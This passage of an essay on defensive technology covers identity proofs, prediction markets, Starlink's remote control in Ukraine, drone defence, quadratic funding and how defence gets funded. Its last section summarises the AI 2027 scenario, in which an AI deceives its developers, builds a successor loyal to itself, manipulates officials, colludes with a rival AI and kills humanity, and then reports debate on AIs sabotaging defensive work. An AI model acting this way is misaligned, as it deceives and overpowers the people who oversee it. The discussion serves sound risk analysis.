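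### Proving that an account is one person

Someone who wanted to cheat the formula could create 50 accounts and have them rate like members of the other camp for a few months. If those accounts and 50 real supporters then praised a note, its ratings would look like the first row of the table. X has extra defences, including a check for groups of accounts that rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). But the attack would be much harder if each person could have only one account.

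X could simply ask for passports to catch duplicate accounts, but it would then know who is rating what. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed. A phone can read the chip, combine the passport's data with the website's name, and scramble the result into a code. It then proves to the website that the code came from a validly signed passport, without showing the passport. The same passport always produces the same code on that site, so a second account is easy to spot. It produces a different code on another site, so the two sites can't tell that they have the same user.

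The website doesn't need a central list of users, but it still relies on governments. A state could sign passports for people who don't exist, or refuse one to a dissident. People without passports are excluded, and anyone with two nationalities can have two accounts. The state also knows the data on each passport, so it might be able to recompute the codes and identify the users. Adding a secret that only the user knows would prevent that, but then somebody has to make sure nobody uses two secrets.

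A company called World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's eyes instead of checking their identity papers, so people without papers can join. Its users rely on the company and its scanners, rather than the state, to identify them. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans.

None of these methods can detect whether a real person is rating honestly. A campaign that needs 50 raters could pay 50 people $20 each and spend only $1,000.

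### Prices as forecasts

Prediction markets make lying expensive without checking anyone's identity. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 60 cents, traders as a group treat the event as about 60% likely. Someone who has good reason to think the chance is 80% can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, and their buying pushes the price up. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, people learn from a market price that this outbreak deserves more attention than the usual false alarms.

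Buterin admits that prediction markets are often flawed, mainly because few people trade on anything but the biggest events. If $5,000 were enough to move a candidate's price from 30 cents to 60, a campaign could appear to be gaining support for less than the cost of a few advertisements. Other traders could profit by betting against the inflated price, which would push it back down, but only if enough of them were watching. Buterin suggests having AIs trade in the quieter markets, which could help with small questions such as whether one town's river will flood.

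Slow dangers are harder for prediction markets to estimate. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only about 61 cents today, so its price understates the probability unless the market pays interest. And nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a low price on that bet would not be evidence that the risk is low.

Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. Polymarket, one of the largest, sends disputes to a vote among people who hold a cryptocurrency called UMA. In March 2025, they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although nobody had signed one. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its guidance but refused refunds. Votes were weighted by holdings, as in Ethereum's Carbonvote, and one large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of them. Even without a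 central judge, a rich minority could have a large say in how a dispute was settled.

### Power, food and spare parts

Households can also depend on distant people for supplies, and may not notice until something goes wrong. In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin praises solar power and batteries for contributing to both decentralisation and resilience. He would like homes and villages to be able to produce much more of their own electricity and food. The last column of the table matters most in a dispute with a supplier.

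| Supply | What people can do locally | What usually comes from elsewhere | Can a supplier cut it off after the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power and batteries | Generate and store electricity | Panels, battery cells, electronics | Usually not, unless it controls the electronics remotely |
| Satellite internet | Set up a terminal | Satellites, rockets, network software | Yes, immediately |
| Food | Store it and grow some | Fertiliser, seed, fuel | Not food already in store |
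| Small-scale manufacturing | Make simple parts and repairs | Chips, motors, raw materials | Usually not, but it can refuse new materials |

Suppose a village clinic uses 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day for a vaccine fridge, lights and a radio. With the equivalent of four hours' full sun a day, two kilowatts of panels would generate about 8 kilowatt-hours, and a 10-kilowatt-hour battery would cover two days without any sun. China makes most of the world's panels, but installed panels run on sunlight and usually last for decades. An embargo would therefore hurt villages that don't yet have panels more than this one.

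Homes with solar panels may still depend on the grid and on the equipment's manufacturer for power. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of 28 April 2025, many homes with solar panels lost it too. Ordinary systems shut down when the grid fails so that they don't electrocute people repairing the lines. To have power during a blackout, a house needs equipment that can disconnect it from the grid and run it separately, and usually a battery as well. Many inverters, which convert a panel's output for household use, also connect to the manufacturer's servers. If the manufacturer can update them remotely, it may be able to turn them off.

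Storing food is simple and fairly cheap. At 2,100 kilocalories a day, one person needs about 54 kilograms of rice and dried beans for 90 days, and a town of 10,000 needs 540 tonnes. Growing food in an emergency is much harder. Gardens help, but large harvests depend on fertiliser from big factories. After a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, smoke or dust could also block much of the sunlight. Researchers have proposed growing seaweed and converting paper mills to make sugar from wood, both of which would probably require large organisations.

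Indoor farms don't solve the problem for a village. A day's food for one person contains about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy. If lamps and plants together turn 2% of the electricity into edible food, growing it takes about 120 kilowatt-hours, roughly four times what an average American home uses in a day. The clinic's panels would supply about a fifteenth of the electricity needed to feed one person.

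Local manufacturing works best for simple, urgently needed items, such as the face shields people 3D-printed early in the Covid pandemic. A village workshop might print a new part for a water pump in an afternoon, using a design from the other side of the world, but it can't make the chip that controls the pump's motor. Designs spread almost as easily as software, so a village may protect itself better by using shared designs and stocking the parts that are hard to make than by trying to make everything itself.

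### Who can switch off Starlink

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows that a tool can have widely scattered users and still be controlled from one place. A soldier can carry a terminal in a backpack and connect within minutes, without cables or phone masts that an enemy could destroy. Buterin's 2023 essay described it as crucial to keeping Ukraine connected. In March 2026, he listed it among "sanctuary technologies", his term for technologies that help people withstand outside pressure. Blockchain Commons, which works on digital tools that people control themselves, objected that Starlink offers no protection if the single corporation that owns it changes its mind.

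By then, that had reportedly happened once. According to a Reuters investigation, Musk ordered engineers in September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) attributes this to three people familiar with the order. According to Brovko's summary of the report, *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*, the engineers turned off at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted a plan to surround Russian troops. SpaceX disputes the report, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

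Ukraine later benefited from the same kind of control. Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals smuggled in through other countries, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Shutting down the whole network was impossible because both armies used it. So at the end of January 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX began blocking signals to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, The Insider reports. They then disconnected every terminal not on an approved list. Civilians had to visit a government service centre to add theirs, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*.

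A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian attacks fell in some areas afterwards, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukrainian officers have an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since Russia had reportedly deployed thousands of terminals. Terminals that anyone could once use now needed approval from both a state and a company, but the change probably benefited Ukraine overall.

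Ukraine's own drones had kept working because they could use Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On 14 October 2026, during a dispute between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, they began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80, and a day later it rose again. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that sources in the Western press blame the Trump administration, though it remains unclear exactly how the decisions were made. Under those limits, a terminal in a trench would still have worked, but an interceptor drone chasing a Russian attack drone at 180 kilometres an hour would have lost its connection. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's best interceptors became practically useless.

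In *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) describe militaries rushing to find alternatives to Starlink. Averre's account of the options is discouraging. Europe's OneWeb has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals are heavy and can cost $10,000, and even the new backpack version weighs about nine kilograms. The European Union does not expect to launch the first satellites of its own network, IRIS², until 2029. A SpaceX rocket carried Ukraine's first satellite for an independent network into orbit on 1 October 2026, and OneWeb is also preparing to launch its first 32 replacement satellites with SpaceX.

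Even an expensive second network would still help, because a supplier has less power over customers who can go elsewhere. But if both networks need the same company's rockets, that company could slow the replacement of old satellites in both by refusing to launch new ones. Such a refusal would take years to weaken an existing network, whereas a speed limit took effect overnight.

### Cheap drones

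The interceptors that lost their connection are about as defensive as a weapon can be, but most drones are harder to classify. Ukraine has used small ones, many costing a few hundred dollars, to help hold off a much larger army. Soldiers and vehicles have to move to take ground, which makes them easier for a drone to find than defenders who are dug in. Many small workshops can assemble drones, so a missile strike on one factory doesn't stop production, though the workshops still import many of the parts, often from China. Drones also help Russia defend land it has already taken, as trenches helped the German army do in the First World War.

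People also use drones to attack places far from the front. In late 2025, a Russian unit used drones with live video to hit moving vehicles on the highway that supplies much of Ukraine's eastern front, Meduza reports. The Insider describes strikes between 50 and 250 kilometres behind the lines, and one attack involving a passenger train. In a larger operation in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. Destroying bombers there protected people, because the bombers had been firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, but a terrorist group with a lorry could use the same method against an airport.

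Whether defence is affordable depends on how much there is to defend. Suppose an attack drone costs $35,000, an interceptor costs $3,000, and half the interceptors hit. Shooting down one drone then takes two interceptors on average and costs $6,000, so the defensive advantage (the attacker's cost divided by the defender's) is nearly 6. But suppose there are 50 power stations, and the attacker can send 20 drones at any one of them. If interceptors can't move between sites in time, the defender needs 40 at each, or 2,000 in all. They cost $6 million, compared with $700,000 for the attack, and the defensive advantage falls to about 0.12.

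The defender's position improves if the attacks continue, because each attack uses up only 40 interceptors and leaves the rest. Early warning and longer-range interceptors would help more, since one group could then protect several power stations. But an interceptor that can fly further and carry more explosive is also a better weapon for attacking a lorry or a house.

Buterin was uneasy about military technology for a related reason. In 2023, he wrote that it was easy to see American weapons as a force for good when they were going to Ukraine, but that being enthusiastic about them in general meant assuming the strongest power would reliably be on the right side. Weaker groups can also have cheap drones, so supporters of drones have to make a similar assumption about those groups rather than about the strongest power.

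## How money and rules steer development toward defence

An army at war will pay for interceptor drones because it can watch them bring down attackers. Clean air in a bus station is harder to sell. Most of the people it protects haven't paid for it, and they never find out which illnesses they avoided.

### Why people buy too little protection

Suppose a town of 10,000 households could clean the air in its schools, buses and clinics for $300,000 a year, and this would be worth $60 a year to each household. The town would gain $600,000 of protection, twice the cost, but no household would spend $300,000 to get $60 worth. A household would also lose money by contributing only its share. If $30 buys one ten-thousandth of the cleaning, the household that gives it gets 0.6 cents' worth of protection, while its neighbours together get nearly $60 worth. If the town taxes every household $30 instead,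 each one ends up $30 better off.

Economists call this the free-rider problem, and they use the term "public goods" for shared benefits like the town's clean air. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) point out in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* that private giving falls further short as more people share the benefit. This makes defences against pandemics especially hard to fund through private giving, because they can protect almost everyone in the world.

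Prevention is also hard to charge for. Suppose a $50 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a warning system would halve that chance. The system is worth $500 million a year on average, but in most years there would have been no disaster anyway, so its owner can't show buyers what they got for their money. A vaccine company can at least sell doses during a pandemic. Attacks can be easier to profit from, since criminals who lock a hospital's computers collect the ransom themselves.

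Markets supply protection when the buyer gets most of the benefit, as when a bank pays to secure its own accounts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, accepts that AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse of their models, but its *Preparing for Launch* warns that the risk to the public could be far larger than that incentive. Legal liability could narrow the gap for harms that courts can trace to a company.

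### Ways to pay for defence

Funders can pay before the work, after it, or only if it succeeds, which changes who loses money when a project fails.

| Tool | Who loses most if the project fails? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | The funder has to pick a good team in advance |
| Prize | The competitors | Teams without savings may be unable to enter |
| Advance purchase commitment | The developer and its investors | Someone has to set a price before the product exists |
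| Start-up programme | Founders and investors | The product eventually needs paying customers |
| Public procurement | Usually the supplier | Governments often buy slowly |

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Suppose developing a vaccine costs $200 million and has a 25% chance of success, and each dose would cost $5 to make. If a government promises to buy 100 million doses at $15 each, success would bring in $1 billion after production costs. The average return of $250 million exceeds the development cost, so the project is worth trying. At $12 a dose, the average return falls to $175 million, and a company that cares only about profit won't start. The US government used this approach in its first Covid vaccine order from Pfizer, promising $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

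Start-up programmes suit defences that somebody will eventually buy. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First (EF), which helps people start companies. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced that he would personally run a small group of defensive start-ups in London. He summed up def/acc as "building better defensive technology", which leaves out Buterin's preference for spreading power. Microsoft gave the start-ups credits for its cloud computers. A company selling security software to banks could do well in a programme like this, but one that warns the whole world about new viruses would still need a government or a charity to pay.

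Rules can also create customers for protective technology. Early electric wiring started fires and killed people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* recounts how cities made it safer with electrical codes, insulated wires and independent testing. A wiring code makes each owner pay for protection that also benefits the neighbours. The American policy on DNA screening similarly limits which suppliers federally funded researchers may use.

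The need for rules depends on the threat. IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can use new AI tools quickly. It also wants restrictions in parts of biology, because a bad pandemic could spread faster than anyone could install lamps or distribute vaccines.

### Quadratic funding

All these tools leave a funder or an official to decide which defences are worth having. Buterin favours letting a large group of people decide, and his 2025 follow-up treats the funding of public goods as part of d/acc. In quadratic funding, which he designed with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, people give to projects they value and a sponsor adds enough to reach this total:

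Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ... + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's contribution. The total depends heavily on how many people give, as these three ways of raising $100 show.

| Contributions | Calculation | Total funding | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | (1 × 10)² | $100 | $0 |
| 4 people give $25 each | (4 × 5)² | $400 | $300 |
| 100 people give $1 each | (100 × 1)² | $10,000 | $9,900 |

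If one of the hundred people in the last row gives an extra cent, the project's total rises by about a dollar. That person gets only about a hundredth of the benefit, so multiplying the gift by a hundred roughly cancels the temptation to let others pay. Buterin and colleagues proved that this produces the ideal amount of funding if people act independently, know what each project is worth to them, and ignore the cost to the sponsor.

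*Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) notes that the formula usually calls for more money than the sponsor has. Buterin and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the quadratic total by a fraction, α, and adding (1 − α) times what people gave. With α = 0.1, the hundred $1 gifts would produce 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $100, or $1,090. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) examines another version, which divides only the money in the sponsor's pool.

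Fake identities can quickly drain the pool. Suppose someone poses as 20 people and gives $1 under each name to a project they secretly own. With α = 0.1, they spend $20 and receive 0.1 × $400 + 0.9 × $20, or $58. Buterin and colleagues put the payout at $40 and conclude that a fraudster needs more than ten identities to profit, but their example leaves out the second term of their formula, and with that term included, two identities are enough.

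Real people can also collude. If 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and split the proceeds, each gets back $10,900, a profit of $9,900. But a member who secretly gives nothing still gets $10,692, which is $792 more than the profit from cooperating. This makes the scheme unstable unless members can check who paid, and on a public blockchain they often can. Checking that each account belongs to one person would stop fake identities but not this kind of collusion. Auditing small groups that receive a lot of money would help with both, as would letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, the idea that many Gitcoin users hated.

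In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues report that Ethereum's funding schemes, including Gitcoin's quadratic funding, have distributed over $150 million. After six years, they still consider it unsettled when to pay, whose preferences to count, and how to measure results. Measuring results is especially hard for defence. Some of these schemes pay projects after they have proved useful, but a project that prevents a disaster leaves little to measure.

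Donors may also overlook defences they don't understand. *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+* criticises "popularity contests" and recommends deep funding, which directs money to software that other projects depend on. People judge a sample of these dependencies, and AI models estimate the rest. This could help volunteers who maintain important but little-known code, although somebody still has to choose the judges.

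### Who has paid for what

Buterin made his largest gifts directly rather than through quadratic funding. In 2021, he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million. The Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so most of that money supported rules more than defensive technology. He also gave an Indian Covid relief fund about $1 billion in the same cryptocurrency, at that day's price. The fund later returned $100 million so that he could support Covid research through another fund, Balvi.

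Many other grants for defence are small. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $3.43 million for SecureBio's project to sequence sewage and $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* typically provides $10,000 to $300,000 per project. In *Strengthening AI resilience*, Britain's AI Security Institute announced seed grants for 20 projects to protect infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

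By 2026, the largest new sums were coming from AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, but much of the companies' support was not money. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were contributing credits and access to their models. The government was paying cash, but had not named a director or a start date, or said over what period it would spend the money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, training and technical help for water companies, power grids, community banks and others.

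| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year | Secure AI | Grants | Foresight Institute |
| AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | 20 research projects | Grants | AISI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million being finalised | Biology, cybersecurity, AI safety, young people | Grants | Zaremba |
| UK government | £100 million | AI Biosecurity Lab | Cash | Stan |
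| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | The same lab | Credits, access and support | Stan |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cyberdefence | Subsidised access, training and support | The Straits Times |

A company's credits probably cost it less than their stated value, since it sets the price. They can also turn a defender into a long-term customer. The credits are still useful to a water company that needs its code checked, but they can't be spent on air filters.

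Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to spend over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion on AI resilience and curing diseases combined. He doesn't say how much of the $25 billion will go to resilience, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as money for defence.

IFP tries to supply projects for such funders. Its collection *The Launch Sequence* (2025) began with 16 proposals, seven on security and nine on faster science. They included using AI to rewrite old open-source code in memory-safe languages, and collecting enough genetic data to detect new pathogens reliably. The code proposal won its author grants to explore founding a non-profit. The biggest success IFP reports is a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme inspired by a proposal to change how science is funded. The programme could produce new defences, but its money isn't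 reserved for defence. IFP now pays $10,000 for each full proposal it publishes.

Spending on AI in general is far larger. IFP put funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year, while Stanford University's AI Index put private American investment in AI at $109 billion for 2024, about a thousand times as much. The comparison is rough, because the research figure excludes much of d/acc, such as clean air, and general AI spending also produces defensive tools, including models that find software flaws. But even if the ratio were a hundred to one, private investors would have much more influence than these funders over what gets built first.

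A few people also have a lot of influence over funding for defensive technology. Clifford was the founding chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, and advises The Launch Sequence. So does Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at its foundation. The foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to expand its virus monitoring, while another part of SecureBio tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. SecureBio says it made clear that the grant would not influence what it says about the models. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the assurance would be easier to trust if SecureBio could replace the grant with money from another source.

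### Can anyone choose the order of invention?

Funding defence early does little good if nobody can control the order in which inventions arrive. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Cases like these suggest that once the necessary knowledge exists, someone will soon make the invention whether or not a particular funder helps.

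They don't show that everything has to arrive at a fixed time. Nobody could have made an mRNA vaccine before learning to read genes, but money could still affect how soon one followed. A change of a year or two might be enough. "Adaptation buffer" is IFP's term for the time between a capability first appearing in the most advanced AI models and becoming widely available. If the buffer lasts two years and a defence would take three, funders need to speed up the defence by only a little over a year.

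IFP gives three examples of successful steering. Secrecy and later controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The Human Genome Project put gene sequences in public hands before companies could patent them broadly. Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme, helped produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than usual. These examples are good evidence that governments can change how quickly a technology develops or spreads, and who controls it.

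These cases are weaker evidence for d/acc, partly because IFP chose successful ones. Warp Speed drew on decades of earlier research and began when people were already dying, whereas d/acc depends on funders paying before most people can see the danger. Nuclear controls were easier to monitor because the facilities were large and visible. Governments can also change direction, as the United States did with mRNA vaccines in 2025.

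Funders can also act too early. IFP points out that proving all critical software secure would be very expensive with existing tools, but could suddenly become affordable as AI improves. It suggests tracking that progress and fixing slow government purchasing in the meantime, so that agencies can buy the software when it is ready. This requires much less foresight than planning the order in which all technologies should be invented.

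### Funding the wrong side

Once money is available for defence, people have a reason to describe other work as defensive. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* used the phrase "defensive acceleration" for a programme that gives vetted developers and American government partners access to the company's biology model. The model could help them prepare for a pandemic, but the programme also expands the use of OpenAI's product. Biological knowledge can also help attackers, though vetting reduces that risk.

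A funder can assess a technology labelled defensive by asking what would happen if an attacker got it, and whether the defence would still work if its supplier withdrew. An air filter does well on both questions. A biology model that runs only on its developer's computers does worse, even if it leads to a vaccine that saves many lives.

Honest funders can also misjudge whether a tool is defensive. In 2021, the US Agency for International Development announced DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses before they could infect people. Its supporters saw it as pandemic prevention, but Esvelt warned that the results would help terrorists much more than vaccine developers. The agency ended the programme in 2023.

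Public criticism can prevent harm only if it exposes a mistake in time. If a filter programme doesn't work, the funder has wasted some money, but nobody can take back a published list of dangerous viruses. Funders who can't tell whether a project would help attackers or defenders have good reason to pay for the filters first.

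## Whether defences hold when attackers have stronger AI

When one protective technology fails, another can limit the damage. If a vaccine arrives late, masks may still slow the outbreak, and a hospital that loses its network can go back to paper for a while. The most serious objection to d/acc is that a sufficiently capable AI, or whoever commands it, could defeat all the protections at once.

### The AI 2027 scenario

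In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and several others published AI 2027, a detailed story about how this could happen. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, lets an AI, Agent-4, run much of its research and security. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. It then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

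Agent-5 gives politicians and generals such good advice that they hand it more and more control. It makes a secret deal with the leading Chinese AI, and in 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with one called Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace. By then robots run much of the economy. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. In the story's second ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

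In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) disputed the story's ending. He accepted its rapid progress for the sake of argument, although he expects it to take longer. His main complaint was that the attacker gets stronger while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though the story includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

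### Biology, hacking and persuasion

In biology, Buterin relies on combining several partial defences. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a general boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread 18-fold. If each measles case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would instead infect about 0.8 on average, and the outbreak would die out.

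The result depends heavily on the fourfold figure. The estimated 68% cut from clean air, mentioned earlier, is only about a threefold reduction, and each case would still infect 1.07 people. If the reduction were only the uncertain 9% from the Australian care homes, each case would infect three people.

Buterin also expects constant genetic sequencing to detect a weapon that spreads quietly. He admits that these defences don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that our immune systems might not recognise. Still, he argues that defences might deter an AI without guaranteeing humans a clean victory. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough.

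Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular weapon, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his story. But he disagreed with Buterin's assumption that a friendly AI nearly as strong as the attacker would be there to install the filters and sensors, because he assumed the leading company would have merged with its competitors or driven them out of business.

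Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the long run, because software makers will be able to use AI to find flaws in their code before releasing it. He supports this with a chart of falling bug rates from an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. His better argument is that if the 100 million superintelligent AI copies in the AI 2027 scenario can't write code that keeps attackers out of the machines we depend on to stay alive, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario claims.

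This assumes that the copies want to write secure code. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in AI 2027 belong to one coalition. If a defence hindered them, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Even with cooperative AI, repairs can fall far behind, as they did in Project Glasswing. Kokotajlo added that a secure power grid would not save France from an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Buterin's answer is to keep physical security under local control so that no single AI controls all of it, but a local police force with its own AI would be much weaker than a national army.

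Buterin would defend people against persuasion with an AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. This AI could be slightly weaker than the persuader and still point out the persuader's tricks. Taiwan already has an app, Message Checker, that scans messages on people's phones for scams and rumours. There wouldn't be time to give everyone a good defensive AI, so Buterin would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers.

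But the plot of AI 2027 would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust it because its advice is useful, nothing bad has happened yet, and they are more worried about China. An analyser that looks for scams might find nothing wrong with any of its messages. To protect officials, the analyser would have to detect what Agent-5 was leaving out, and they would have to believe it over an adviser that had served them well for months.

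Kokotajlo also doubts that a loyal analyser would exist, since nobody in that ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had first built an AI that talks people out of the delusions chatbots have encouraged. One missing product doesn't prove that defence will always be late, but it is a good example of a feasible defence that nobody had much reason to sell.

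### Whether anyone can keep up with the leader

In all three fields, Buterin's argument depends on at least one trustworthy AI staying close behind the strongest one. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he thinks six months would probably be too far behind. He also expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a takeover would take years of building robots and factories, so a six-month delay should be fine.

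Which of them is right depends on how AI improves. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power stay the same. If the growth rate rises, a small lead becomes a larger one, and a sudden breakthrough could let the leader take over before anyone else makes the same breakthrough.

A leader that is six months ahead is always twice as capable as its rival if capabilities double every six months, and 64 times as capable if they double every month. If capability is treated as resources in the contest model, the rival would need a defensive advantage of 2 for an even chance in the first case and 64 in the second. Davidson's optimism is reasonable if capabilities double every six months, but few defences would give the rival a 64-fold advantage.

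More competitors make it more likely that somebody builds a trustworthy AI. If three companies each had an independent 20% chance of building one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 49%. But the chances aren't independent, because companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. If the companies all succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeded would be only 20%.

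Lukas Finnveden, replying to Kokotajlo, thought that several untrustworthy AIs would probably work together against humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't instead make a deal with people and report the others. Courts and contracts make people's promises more believable, whereas an AI plotting to break the law has little to back up its promises. Finnveden agreed that such deals were worth trying but doubted that people would offer enough.

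AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American companies only a month behind the leader. One of them builds a trustworthy AI, and humanity survives. But by then the hostile AIs have gained so much influence over foreign governments and weapons that they can bargain for three-quarters of outer space. According to the accompanying commentary, a hostile AI can concentrate on any critical field where attack has the advantage, while a trustworthy one has to ask permission and obey the law.

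These stories help distinguish two kinds of attacker, though none of them is evidence of what will happen. Buterin makes a good case that an AI would find it hard to kill everyone in a world with capable rivals and well-prepared buildings, but his defences help much less against an AI that people have already put in charge of those buildings.

### The adaptation buffer

People who misuse AI are a more familiar danger, and the adaptation buffer usually gives some warning of what they will be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that using this time well is a better plan than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading.

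She distinguishes between the frontier, which is what the best models can do now, and a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so governments only have to watch a few companies there, but reaching a fixed level keeps getting cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

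Toner asks us to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were enforceable partly because a weapon needs enriched uranium, and software has no comparable ingredient.

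*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to use the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing what the AI can do or who has it. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage from a theft by keeping false documents among the real ones, so the thief doesn't know which to believe.

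D/acc focuses mostly on the middle stage, where an attack happens but fails. Repair plans and spare equipment deserve more attention than its supporters usually give them, because they still help when a stronger AI gets past the first defences.

Whether the buffer is long enough is a matter of simple subtraction:

Exposure = time to install defences − time before attackers get the capability − advance warning

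Suppose that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by 8 months, and that defences take 14 months to install. If installation starts when a private model first gains a dangerous capability, people are exposed for 6 months after downloadable models gain it too. The table shows how that period could change.

| Situation | Open models catch up after | Defences take | Advance warning | Exposure |
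|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 months | 14 months | None | 6 months |
| Forecasters see the capability coming | 8 months | 14 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Companies also delay open releases | 11 months | 14 months | 3 months | None |
| Open models catch up sooner | 4 months | 14 months | None | 10 months |

Toner recommends better forecasting and short delays. She objects to trying to stop the spread for ever, which would become more invasive and less effective each year.

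If organisations finished their defences at a steady pace over the 14 months, about 57% would be protected by the time the open models caught up, and the rest would be exposed for three months on average. But the last to finish would probably include small hospitals and water companies, which d/acc is supposed to help most. And if a new dangerous capability appeared every six months, each period of exposure would begin as the previous one ended, so some organisations would always be at risk.

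The 8-month figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because Toner says open models match the best private ones months or years later.

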